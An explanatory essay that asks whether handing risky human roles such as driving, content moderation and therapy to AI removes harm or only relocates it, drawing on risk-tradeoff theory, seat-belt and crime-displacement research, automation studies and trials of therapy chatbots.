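# Does replacing a risky human role with AI remove harm or relocate it?

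## The argument for replacing risky human roles, and what it claims

The substitution argument is the claim that giving a harmful or dangerous human role to artificial intelligence (AI) lowers total harm. The best-known version is that computers should drive cars because they would kill fewer people than human drivers do. Companies and commentators now make the same or a similar argument for software that reviews violent posts on social media, and for chatbots that treat mental distress or keep people company.

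The reasoning is older than these products. Roboticists have for decades justified their machines by pointing to "dull, dirty, and dangerous" work, mostly assuming the work was bad without examining it closely. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 919 robotics publications from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase. Only 25 defined any of the three words, and only 80 named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer.

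### What the argument assumes

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. A human role carries harm, to the person in it or to others.
2. AI in the same role carries less harm.
3. Nothing else changes.
4. So total harm falls.

Few people dispute that these roles carry harm. Most of the public debate is over whether AI carries less, which people can at least measure, given enough miles driven or posts reviewed. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that nothing else changes, which usually goes unstated. Without it, we know only that the machine does this particular job with less harm.

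In *Robots on the Road*, the philosopher Howard estimates that the fastest possible switch to driverless cars would save a million lives a year and prevent as many as fifty million injuries, at minimal economic cost and "with no serious negative impact of any other kind". Howard is unusual in stating that last claim explicitly. If it is true, little more is needed to reach Howard's conclusion that any delay is a moral failing.

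If a human does harm *h* per unit of work over an amount of work *V*, total harm is *hV*. After the switch, the machine does harm *a* per unit over an amount of work *W*, and the change causes further harm *E* elsewhere, so the new total is *aW + E*. The switch reduces total harm only if *aW + E* is less than *hV*. Knowing that *a* is smaller than *h* is not enough to establish this without also knowing *W* and *E*.

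In an invented example, human drivers injure 10 people per million trips and a machine injures 4. If people still take a million trips and nothing else changes, injuries fall by six. If cheap rides raise the number of trips to 2.5 million, the machine injures 10 people and the reduction is lost. This is a volume effect, a change in total harm that comes from the activity growing or shrinking. If trips stay level but six people are harmed in some job that the machine depends on, the reduction is also lost, although the machine is safer per trip in all three cases.

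Researchers who study how people work with machines have long distrusted the assumption that a robot can take a human's place without changing anything else. The cognitive scientists David Woods and Erik Hollnagel coined the term "substitution myth" for it. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *substitution myth* entry gives extra maintenance, altered workflow and changed group dynamics as typical hidden drawbacks. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticized the lists engineers used to sort tasks by whether people or machines do them better. They argued that automating a task also transforms the work of the people who remain, who have to adapt their skills and routines.

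Nakajima and colleagues use garbage trucks as an example. The US occupational-safety institute recommends trucks with mechanical arms because they spare collectors' backs. But such a truck needs only one worker, who sits in the cab with a joystick, and the job loses much of the variety and company that collectors valued. The change may well be worthwhile despite that loss.

### Four roles and who is at risk in them

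Drivers endanger themselves, their passengers and everybody near the road. Human driving kills more than 36,000 people a year in the United States, according to Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, a philosophy paper, cites collisions as the leading cause of death among children, teenagers and young adults. The proposed replacement is a car that operates with no human driver in it, within set places and conditions (Level 4 automation). Because drivers impose risk on people who never agreed to it, the argument can extend to making driverless cars mandatory. That philosophy paper holds that the usual reasons for mandatory vaccination also support this. Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*, a submission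 to Australia's transport commission, argues that selling driverless cars is wrong as long as they are no safer than human drivers, but that once they are safer for third parties, the moral pressure shifts to people who want to keep driving.

Content moderation puts the moderator at risk. Moderators review posts that users or software have flagged and decide what stays up. The BBC's *I was moderating hundreds of horrific and traumatising videos* reports that this material includes beheadings, mass killings, child abuse and hate speech. Watching it can injure the moderator. But moderators' decisions also affect everyone else on the platform. A moderator can leave up something that breaks the rules (a missed violation) or take down something that doesn't (a wrongful removal), and both mistakes harm users.

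Companies are already cutting these jobs. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reported that TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside vendors and use AI for "repetitive reviews of graphic content". People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta's announcement is mostly about accuracy and speed. It describes the graphic reviews as work "better-suited to technology" but does not mention injury to the reviewers, which is central to other people's case for replacing them.

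The argument fits therapists awkwardly because they mostly help. They can still do harm by misjudging a patient, choosing a treatment that makes things worse, or abusing the patient's trust. Doctors call injury caused by care itself *iatrogenic*, and the legal scholar Wiener (1998) applied the term to public policy in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. The more obvious problem is that many people in distress have no therapist, because they can't pay, the wait is too long, or they don't want anyone to know. So a therapy chatbot (a conversational program that people build or use to treat or relieve mental distress) sometimes replaces a human therapist and is sometimes used by people who didn't have one.

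Friends, partners and strangers online make up the most loosely defined of the four roles, and hardly anyone does it as a job. People in this role can hurt, bully, cheat or exploit someone, or be absent when needed. An AI companion is a conversational program that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. It can't physically attack anyone, and it is available at any hour. Most of the risk in this role falls on the person looking for company, though friends and family have a stake in whether that person keeps seeing them.

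### Removed harm and relocated harm

Replacing a human with AI removes a harm if it would have happened with the human in the role and now happens to nobody, and relocates it if it now falls on other people, results from other failures, or goes unrecorded.

Automating content moderation may shift some of the harm from moderators to users. When software takes down a beheading video, no reviewer has to watch it. But Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the *Guardian* the company's AI often removes posts it shouldn't, and that users now have more trouble getting mistakes reversed. Meta disputes this and says its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people do.

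In the classic case, aviation introduced automatic cockpit devices partly in the hope that replacing human functions would eliminate human error. *Reflections on Human Error* argues that automation instead changes the crew's role and the kind of error they make, and that the result may be fewer but more critical errors. This change exposes the same passengers to a different danger.

Some harm may also go uncounted. Driverless cars rely on technicians who step in remotely when a car gets stuck, and Nakajima and colleagues note that few people outside the companies knew about this work when the cars first appeared. They put data labellers, who tag examples for AI systems to learn from, in the same class of hidden work. Crash statistics don't include injuries in these jobs. Injury records for the human roles being replaced were never complete either, since workers may be afraid to report an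 injury to a supervisor or may not connect an illness with the job. A search for uncounted harm therefore has to cover the time before the change as well as after it.

This argument has a close precedent in the study of regulation. In *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple (1985) observed that a safety rule can reduce a risk or merely shift it to another technology or person. If a rule requires the owners of city buildings to reinforce their masonry, bricks stop falling on passers-by, but a worker may fall from the scaffolding.

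Ten years later, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener developed the observation into a classification in their book *Risk vs. Risk*, which Esty reviewed in 1996 in *What's the Risk in Risk?* They call the danger a policy is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger the policy creates a countervailing risk. They sort the outcomes by whether the kind of harm changes and whether the victims change. If some of the original harm comes back, as when people drive more because their cars use less fuel, they call it a risk offset. A new kind of harm to the same people is a risk substitution, and the same kind of harm to new people is a risk transfer. A risk transformation changes both, as would happen if a policy spared a moderator trauma but caused a user's account to be wrongly deleted.

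Any of these can also involve harm that the records don't cover. The closest concept in Graham and Wiener is the "omitted voice", a group outside a regulator's jurisdiction whose losses the regulator has little reason to weigh.

### Compared with what?

Both definitions depend on a baseline, which is what would have happened without the AI. The baseline can be a human in the role, a worse human service, or no service at all, so the same chatbot can have different effects depending on what it replaces. Even a decent chatbot can be a loss if it replaces a good weekly therapist, while a mediocre one can help someone who has nobody to call. It could also be worse than nothing, for example if it keeps that person from looking for help that does exist.

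The other roles have the same problem. A robotaxi ride might replace a drunk driver, a careful one, or a train. An AI companion might replace an evening with friends or an evening alone. Meta says its newer moderation systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier moderation covered around 80 languages. For a post in one of the added languages, the baseline may be close to no moderation.

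Relocated harm must also be measured against a baseline. Wiener makes this point about toxic-waste clean-ups, which put workers at risk. The harm to attribute to the clean-up is the difference between that risk and the risk the same workers would have faced in another job. By the same rule, a data labeller's injury counts against the AI only to the extent that it exceeds the harm the labeller would have suffered in their next-best job.

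Some disputes about driverless cars are really about whether replacing human drivers removes harm or relocates it. In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (December 2025), the security writer Schneier described two opposing arguments and called both compelling. A neurosurgeon had compared driverless cars in the *New York Times* to a drug that works so well that researchers stop the trial early, because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone the placebo. A writer whose book *Driving Intelligence* was about to appear also used a drug-trial analogy, but argued that a company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying the patients would have died anyway.

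The neurosurgeon's argument is the better one about total harm. Drug trials compare deaths among treated patients with deaths among untreated patients, and they do not stop at the first death. The other view still makes a valid point about consent and scrutiny. A cancer patient agrees to join a trial, and somebody investigates if the patient dies, but a pedestrian has not agreed to anything.

### The case at its strongest

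Proponents can drop the claim that nothing else changes without weakening their argument much. They need only claim that whatever else changes is smaller than the saving or, in the notation above, that *E* is less than *hV − aW*. Many good safety measures meet this condition. Whipple catalogues many risks that moved, but still says it would be stupid to ban seat belts because they occasionally do harm. Wiener thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, even counting side effects. Critics therefore have to say how much harm is relocated, because finding some does not refute the argument.

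Proponents also complain, fairly, that a robotaxi stopping awkwardly in traffic makes headlines while most human crashes go unnoticed. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls human driving a "mass-casualty system we have normalized". In the GHSA statement, Adkins asks that the standard be "progress, not perfection", as with seat belts and airbags.

For moderation, the writer Charles Arthur made the argument most sharply, in a remark quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. When humans do the job, Arthur wrote, the material traumatises them and people disapprove; when AI does it, "traumatising nobody, we complain about lost jobs and accountability". Arthur has a point, since anyone who objects to both arrangements should say which is worse or propose a third. Heer replied that both kinds of moderation have serious problems, and that Meta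 helped create the dilemma by growing its platforms so large. The second point concerns *V*, the volume of posts, which the choice between human and machine takes as fixed. Whether AI moderation traumatises nobody also depends on who labelled the graphic examples used to train the software.

A randomised trial can compare a chatbot with a chosen alternative, and crash or platform records can show how often certain failures happen across a huge number of uses, but both cover only the people and events their designers chose to count. Worker studies, investigations and court cases cover some of those left out. They can establish that a harm exists and how it came about, but seldom how common it is.

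## How harm can move instead of disappearing

In the comparison of *aW + E* with *hV*, the single letter *E* stands for everything that goes wrong somewhere else. That is too coarse for finding out where harm went. A fuller account has a separate line for each affected group and each type of harm, with three numbers multiplied on every line. Volume is how much of the activity takes place, such as trips or posts. Rate is how often the harm happens per unit of activity, and severity is how bad it is each time. Total harm is the sum of the lines:

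*H* = Σ (*V* × *r* × *s*), over every affected group and every type of harm

### The break-even rule

Take one line and keep severity fixed. If a new technology cuts the rate by a share *e* while volume grows by a factor *v*, harm goes from *V* × *r* × *s* to *vV* × (1 − *e*)*r* × *s*. Dividing the second by the first gives the change in harm:

*v*(1 − *e*)

Harm falls only if this factor is below 1, which means that *v* must stay below 1/(1 − *e*). An 80% cut leaves a fifth of the old rate, so total harm returns to its old level if volume grows fivefold. The same happens at twofold growth for a 50% cut and at twentyfold growth for a 95% cut.

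The same percentage cut in harm per use is less certain to reduce total harm with chatbots than with cars, because chatbot use could grow much more. People could easily send a chatbot twenty times as many messages as they ever sent a therapist, but they are unlikely to ride in cars twenty times as much as they do now.

The rule counts only harm, so it leaves out the benefit of extra trips, which people take because they want to get somewhere. Most people would consider twice the travel with the same number of injuries an improvement, but under this rule it counts as no change.

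Another invented example combines growth in volume with harm to a second group. Users of a platform flag a million posts a year, and human reviewers check all of them. The work makes 100 reviewers ill for 50 days each. Reviewers also wrongly remove 1,000 posts, and each mistake gives the post's author one bad day. Software then takes over most of the viewing. Illness per post falls by 80%, wrongful removals per post double, and the number of flagged posts doubles.

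| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Reviewers who fall ill | 100 | 40 |
| Bad days for reviewers (50 each) | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Bad days for users (1 each) | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Total bad days | 6,000 | 6,000 |

A count of harm to reviewers alone would show a 60% fall, but total harm is unchanged. That result depends heavily on how bad a wrongful removal is. If each one counts as half a day, the total drops from 5,500 to 4,000, but if each counts as two days, it rises from 7,000 to 10,000. Data on error rates can't settle how many wrongly deleted posts are as bad as one traumatised reviewer.

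Graham and Wiener's 1995 classification of risk-risk trade-offs can serve as a checklist for harms missing from an assessment. These trade-offs arise because someone responsible for one harm reduces it in a way that increases another, often one that is somebody else's responsibility. Some of the four outcomes in the classification are easier to miss than others. A risk offset, where the original harm gradually returns, shows up in the records people already keep. A risk transformation brings a new kind of harm to new victims, so it shows up only if somebody was already tracking both that harm and those people.

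### Drivers who feel safer

The best-known argument for a risk offset comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 studied the first US car-safety rules. These rules, from 1966, required seat belts and other safety devices in all vehicles. Peltzman argued that because a belt makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, the driver goes a little faster and crashes more often. For the driver, the less severe injuries and more frequent crashes may cancel out, but pedestrians face the extra crashes without the protection of a belt.

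In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman and Strong recount that Peltzman's research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the safety devices, compared it with the actual rate, and couldn't find any benefit. On further analysis, the rules requiring them seemed to have made accidents more frequent but less harmful, leaving driver deaths about the same.

Later studies mostly contradict the claim that careless driving completely offsets the benefit of car safety devices. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefit of the devices was much larger. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use and deaths across US states from 1983 to 1997. Belts can't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belts make drivers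 careless, deaths in these groups should rise as belt use rises. The study found that as belt use rose, deaths fell among people in cars and didn't change significantly among people outside them.

Cohen and Einav could also explain why some earlier studies had found the opposite. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together without belts causing any deaths. Once they allowed for this, the apparent harm to people outside the car was no longer significant.

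*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) added 22 years of data and a newer statistical method. It found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. The main estimates show no effect on deaths among people outside the vehicle. A few alternative estimates show a rise, mainly those that gave populous states more weight and looked at states that had tightened a weaker law. So a small offset in some places is still possible.

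The size of the benefit is still disputed. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60% according to crash tests and police crash reports, but by only about 10% according to studies of whole populations. They think the higher figures are inflated because crash data leave out people who didn't crash, so they can't show a change in how often people crash.

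That criticism of crash data is sound, but the gap between the expected and observed falls in deaths is smaller than it looks. Cohen and Einav found that the stricter kind of belt law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. If belts halve a wearer's risk and driving doesn't change, such a law should cut occupant deaths by only a little over a tenth. Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 5 to 9%, which is not far below that. Careless driving might explain the remaining difference, but so might cautious people being the first to obey the law.

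Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and would ask a student who handed it in to redo it. But Peltzman stands by the theory and says critics also accept it but disagree about how large the response is in particular cases.

A fully driverless car removes the driver's part in this response, since the person inside no longer chooses the speed. Maheshri and Winston note that passengers still choose where and when to travel, so much of any remaining response would be a change in how much people travel. Pedestrians and other drivers might also take more chances around a car they expect to brake for them, but seat-belt data can't be used to test this.

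### Crime that moves and crime that doesn't

Criminologists have checked many times whether harm relocates. They use the term displacement for harm that moves to a nearby place, group or type after being suppressed in another. *Defining Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of crime.

Displacement doesn't always cancel the benefit. In the Center's example, a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 more happen in another, so there are 50 fewer crimes overall. Criminologists compare the two changes using the weighted displacement quotient. The Center calls displacement "benign" when the moved crime does less harm than the original and "malign" when the move makes matters worse, for example by shifting crime onto more vulnerable people. It also considers a shift from a few repeat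 victims to a larger pool benign. By that standard, moving harm from 100 reviewers to thousands of mildly annoyed users could be an improvement even if the total harm stayed the same.

A crackdown can also reduce crime in neighbouring streets, because offenders who hear about it may not know where it ends and avoid those streets too. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. According to the review *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, Ron Clarke and David Weisburd coined the longer form of the term in 1994, and displacement is rarely total.

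Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Most evaluations allowed several checks, for different forms of displacement or in different places. Of the 572 checks, 26% found displacement and 27% found diffusion, meaning that crime also fell beyond the project's target (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *The Evidence on Displacement*). In 13 studies, Guerette and Bowers could estimate the overall effect after accounting for movement between places. Where crime had moved, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction in the targeted area.

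These figures may be too low. Nearly half the checks looked for crime moving to another place, which is easy to map. Only 31 looked for crime moving to another time, but displacement turned up most often in that group, in 11 of the 31. The Center also warns that offenders may move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data, or switch to crimes that victims rarely report.

Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern when they reviewed 65 studies of extra policing at crime hot spots in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*. The benefits were more likely to spread to surrounding areas than crime was to move there.

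The main counterexample is a very large experiment in Bogotá, described in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021). The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither for eight months. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but in most cases it appeared to move to neighbouring ones. The 2019 working paper of the same name ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 to 3%, but found suggestive evidence of a 5% fall in homicides and rapes across the city.

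Whether harm relocates therefore has to be checked in each case. Blattman and colleagues suggest that property crime moves more readily than violence because the motive lasts. If they are right, the first cases to check are those where someone has a lasting motive to cause harm. A drowsy driver doesn't want to crash, so a crash that a computer prevents won't move to another road. Someone who wants to spread beheading videos has a lasting motive, and will probably try another account or platform when software blocks the first.

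### The work and the blame left to people

Automation rarely removes every person from a system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

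Both tasks are harder than they look. Manual skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Under manual control, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in a sudden failure. Something unusual has probably gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation.

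Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't stay alert for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. If a computer was given the job because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, a person can't check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task". The better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

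Automation reduces the rate of ordinary trouble, but the remaining failures may be more severe. Harm to the operator's own health should be counted separately, since Bainbridge also reports a preliminary study that linked hard-to-control processes with stress and poor health. But Bainbridge gives no accident totals from before and after automation, so the paper is better evidence of how supervision fails than of whether total harm increased.

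The problem is also smaller where a machine can safely stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight doesn't have that option. A driverless car can usually stop, but not always in a good place.

When a person supervising an automated system fails to prevent an accident, people tend to blame the supervisor. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) begins with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The safety driver, who was there to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

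Elish's main historical case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained out. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

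Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners on valve tests. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still stressed the human failures.

Blame can hurt the operator, who may lose a career or go to prison over something they could hardly have prevented. It can also keep the accident rate up, because if a plant dismisses an operator and keeps the same control panel, the panel will probably confuse the next operator too. Elish shows how this happens in a few famous accidents, but they don't show how often it happens.

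### One fault in every copy

Three Mile Island had at least two of every safety system, but several failed together, which Elish describes as a common-mode failure. AI products raise a related problem, a shared failure, in which one fault appears in every copy of a system at once. Thousands of cars or millions of conversations can depend on the same software.

Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. On average there is one mistake a day, and a day with even ten is very rare. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same program, and on one day in 1,000 something triggers a fault in all of them. The average is still one mistake a day, but 1,000 mistakes happen on one day and none on the other 999.

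If severity stays the same, total harm over the years does too. But severity may rise, since a city can send ambulances to one crash far more easily than to a thousand at once. Backups also become much less useful. Two independent checkers who each fail one time in 1,000 will both fail one time in a million. If the second checker is a copy of the first and has the same fault, both will fail one time in 1,000.

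Shared faults also make a good safety record less informative. A thousand cars that have never driven on a certain kind of flooded road provide no more evidence about it than one car does. But a company that finds the fault can fix it in every car, while human drivers can't all be corrected at once. Robotaxi recalls are real examples of shared faults. Whether such faults add more harm than shared repairs remove has been studied much less than seat belts or crime displacement.

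### Recent claims about AI governance

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that regulation also displaces harm when it sorts AI systems into risk categories and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones. Paz expects companies to adapt by splitting a high-risk system into parts that each fall below the threshold, moving functions to another jurisdiction, or passing the risk on to customers. Harm then appears to fall in the regulated area while it rises where fewer people are looking.

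These responses are all plausible and resemble what offenders do when police close off an opportunity. But Paz supports the claim with theory about complex systems and doesn't measure any harm before and after a rule. The argument is also hard to refute as it stands, because any fall in recorded harm can be explained as harm moving somewhere unrecorded.

In *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation*, Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues (2026) report a pattern they call "Harms shifted rather than resolved". The evidence is from a two-hour workshop with 12 researchers who study how people interact with driverless vehicles. The participants invented stories, including one about a seven-year-old adopted by a self-driving street cleaner, then proposed designs and policies to deal with what might go wrong. In the street-cleaner group, the policy team proposed subsidies for makers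 of vehicles that had few conflicts with people. The design team responded with a button that let people switch off conflict recording.

That example shows how a rule can reward hiding a harm. But the organisers had told the design teams to comply formally with each policy while introducing new harmful consequences, so harms were almost certain to shift. Yu and colleagues present the workshop as a way to think of possible side effects, and it is useful for that, but it does not estimate how often real rules have them.

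To test Paz's claim, somebody would have to choose a particular AI rule, predict where the harm should reappear, and count it there before and after the rule takes effect. The Bogotá researchers did much the same when they measured crime on the streets next to those with extra patrols.

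## Trials and scripted tests of therapy chatbots

The comparison group determines what a trial can show, because a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces. Many trials compare the chatbot with no treatment. A few recent ones include human therapists, but usually not in weekly one-hour individual sessions.

### How people fare with a therapist and without one

For many people with a mental disorder, the alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment, even in high-income countries. Among people with depression, only 23% in high-income countries and 8% in poorer ones get treatment that meets minimal standards. Waits for mental health services average more than three months.

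Some people get worse during therapy, but some of them would have declined anyway. In 2018 the psychologist Pim Cuijpers and colleagues pooled trials of psychotherapy for adult depression and found that a median of about 4% of patients deteriorated in therapy, compared with 11% in the comparison groups. On balance, therapy prevented deterioration, but it can still harm individuals. In a survey of patients in England and Wales that Mike Crawford and colleagues published in 2016, about one in twenty reported lasting bad effects from psychological treatment.

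If 7% of a chatbot's users get worse, that is three more people per hundred than if they had received therapy like that in Cuijpers's trials, and four fewer than if they had received no treatment.

### Chatbots against no treatment

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College that uses generative AI to compose its replies instead of choosing them from a script. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks and access without prompts for another four. The rest formed a waitlist control, a comparison group that gets no treatment until the trial ends.

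Symptoms of all three conditions fell further with Therabot than on the waitlist, at both four and eight weeks. The difference was 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations for depression, about 0.8 for anxiety and 0.6 to 0.8 for eating disorders. (A standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores vary, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.) Users spent about six hours with the program on average. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), they trusted it about as much as people trust a mental health professional.

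These are good results for people who would otherwise have had no therapy. They can't show that replacing a therapist is safe or effective, because no one in the trial had a therapist. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length.

Comparing a treatment with a waitlist can also make the treatment look better than it is. People on the waitlist may put off looking for help elsewhere because they know it is coming, while people who have just received a new program expect to improve and may answer questionnaires accordingly. Some of the measured benefit may come from being in the treated group rather than from anything the chatbot wrote.

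Kuta and colleagues ran a smaller trial that also tested whether a chatbot has to be built for therapy. For three weeks, 44 adults used ChatMind, an app that offers structured, goal-oriented therapy, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. Compared with the untreated group, both chatbot groups improved on one depression questionnaire, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither group improved significantly on a second depression questionnaire, on anxiety or on well-being, and the two chatbot groups did not differ significantly on any measure.

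The trial doesn't show that the two programs are equally good. Its planned group size was large enough to reliably detect only a very large effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either program. Still, a company that charges for a specialised chatbot can't use this trial to show that its product is better than a general one. In the therapy program, 39% of participants completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group.

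### Chatbots against workbooks and older programs

An active control is a comparison group that gets another treatment or activity. It helps researchers separate the chatbot's own effect from the effects of time, attention and expecting to get better.

The company Limbic tested its app, Limbic Care, this way with 540 adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. For six weeks, 322 had the app and 218 had a PDF workbook with the same exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. App users spent an average of 61 minutes on the material over the six weeks, compared with 16 minutes for workbook users.

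App users' symptoms didn't improve more than workbook users' did. On a 21-point anxiety scale, scores fell by 2.7 points with the app and 3.5 with the workbook. On a 27-point depression scale, they fell by 3.0 points with the app and 2.8 with the workbook. Neither difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for the groups' starting scores. About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported an adverse event, a category broad enough to include a fall or a stressful day at work.

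App users who chose the longer "guided sessions" improved more on anxiety, which Limbic's researchers see as a sign that personalised help works. They may be right, but people who finish guided sessions may also be more motivated or already recovering. The randomised comparison of the app with the workbook avoids this problem, and it found no overall advantage for the app. Because it had no untreated group, it can't show whether the app and the workbook both helped or both groups recovered with time.

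Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, assigned 160 adults to one of two versions of the chatbot Woebot for two weeks in 2023. One version was generative and the other followed written rules. Satisfaction and users' sense of a bond with the program were similar in both groups, and neither version led to a serious adverse event. The team, which worked for Woebot's maker, reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found that none broke the rules set for the program.

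Those rules banned medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. When one user wrote only that they felt hungover, the program answered that this can mean having a good time and creating memories. The reviewers marked the reply as undesirable, but it counted as a pass because it broke none of the rules. The trial is evidence that developers can keep a generative program within set limits, at least when software checks every message to and from the user, as it did here. The researchers didn't design the trial to detect differences between the groups, and it was too short to show whether people got better.

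The average benefit of therapy chatbots looks much smaller than Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. On average, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, but a more cautious calculation couldn't rule out no effect. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, few followed people beyond three months, and most reported little about safety.

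Yesil concludes that using these chatbots on their own is "an unvalidated clinical gamble". That seems too strong for someone who would otherwise get no therapy, since a small average benefit at almost no cost may be worth having. Yesil's conclusion is about right for a clinic thinking of cutting therapists' hours.

### Chatbots against human therapists

The largest trial with a human comparison comes from Israel. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed university students to one of three groups for 12 weeks. One group used Kai, a chatbot that works through messaging apps, another attended weekly 90-minute group therapy led by a licensed psychologist, and the third stayed on a waiting list. Anxiety fell more in the Kai group than in either of the others.

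A companion paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives the average scores for a slightly smaller count of 977 students. The anxiety scale is the same 21-point scale that Limbic used.

| | Anxiety before | Anxiety after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Waitlist | 7.5 | 8.7 |

Kai's users finished about two points less anxious than the other groups, but more than half of that gap came from the other groups getting worse. Students in group therapy became as anxious as students who got no treatment. Shoshani told Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, that the study took place during prolonged national stress, which may explain why anxiety rose but not why therapy made no difference.

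For anxiety, then, Kai beat a human treatment that wasn't working. With about 20 members, each group had little time for any one student, and everyone followed much the same agenda. Kai adapted to each user and was available at any hour. A fairer test of replacing a therapist would compare Kai with individual therapy, or at least with a group treatment that beats the waitlist.

The depression results are more informative because group therapy did beat the waitlist on that outcome. Kai also beat the waitlist, and did better than group therapy by 0.65 points on a 27-point scale, though that difference missed the strict threshold the team had set to allow for testing several outcomes. So Kai was probably about as good as a modestly effective human treatment for mildly depressed students. That is still impressive for a program that can talk to any number of people at once.

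Dolan identifies Shoshani as both a professor and the chief psychologist at Kai's maker. The companion paper describes the trial as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers publicly filed their plan in advance, but according to its dates, they registered about a month after data collection began. No one had finished the 12 weeks by then, so the delay matters less than a longer one would have. More than a third of participants had stopped answering by the three-month follow-up.

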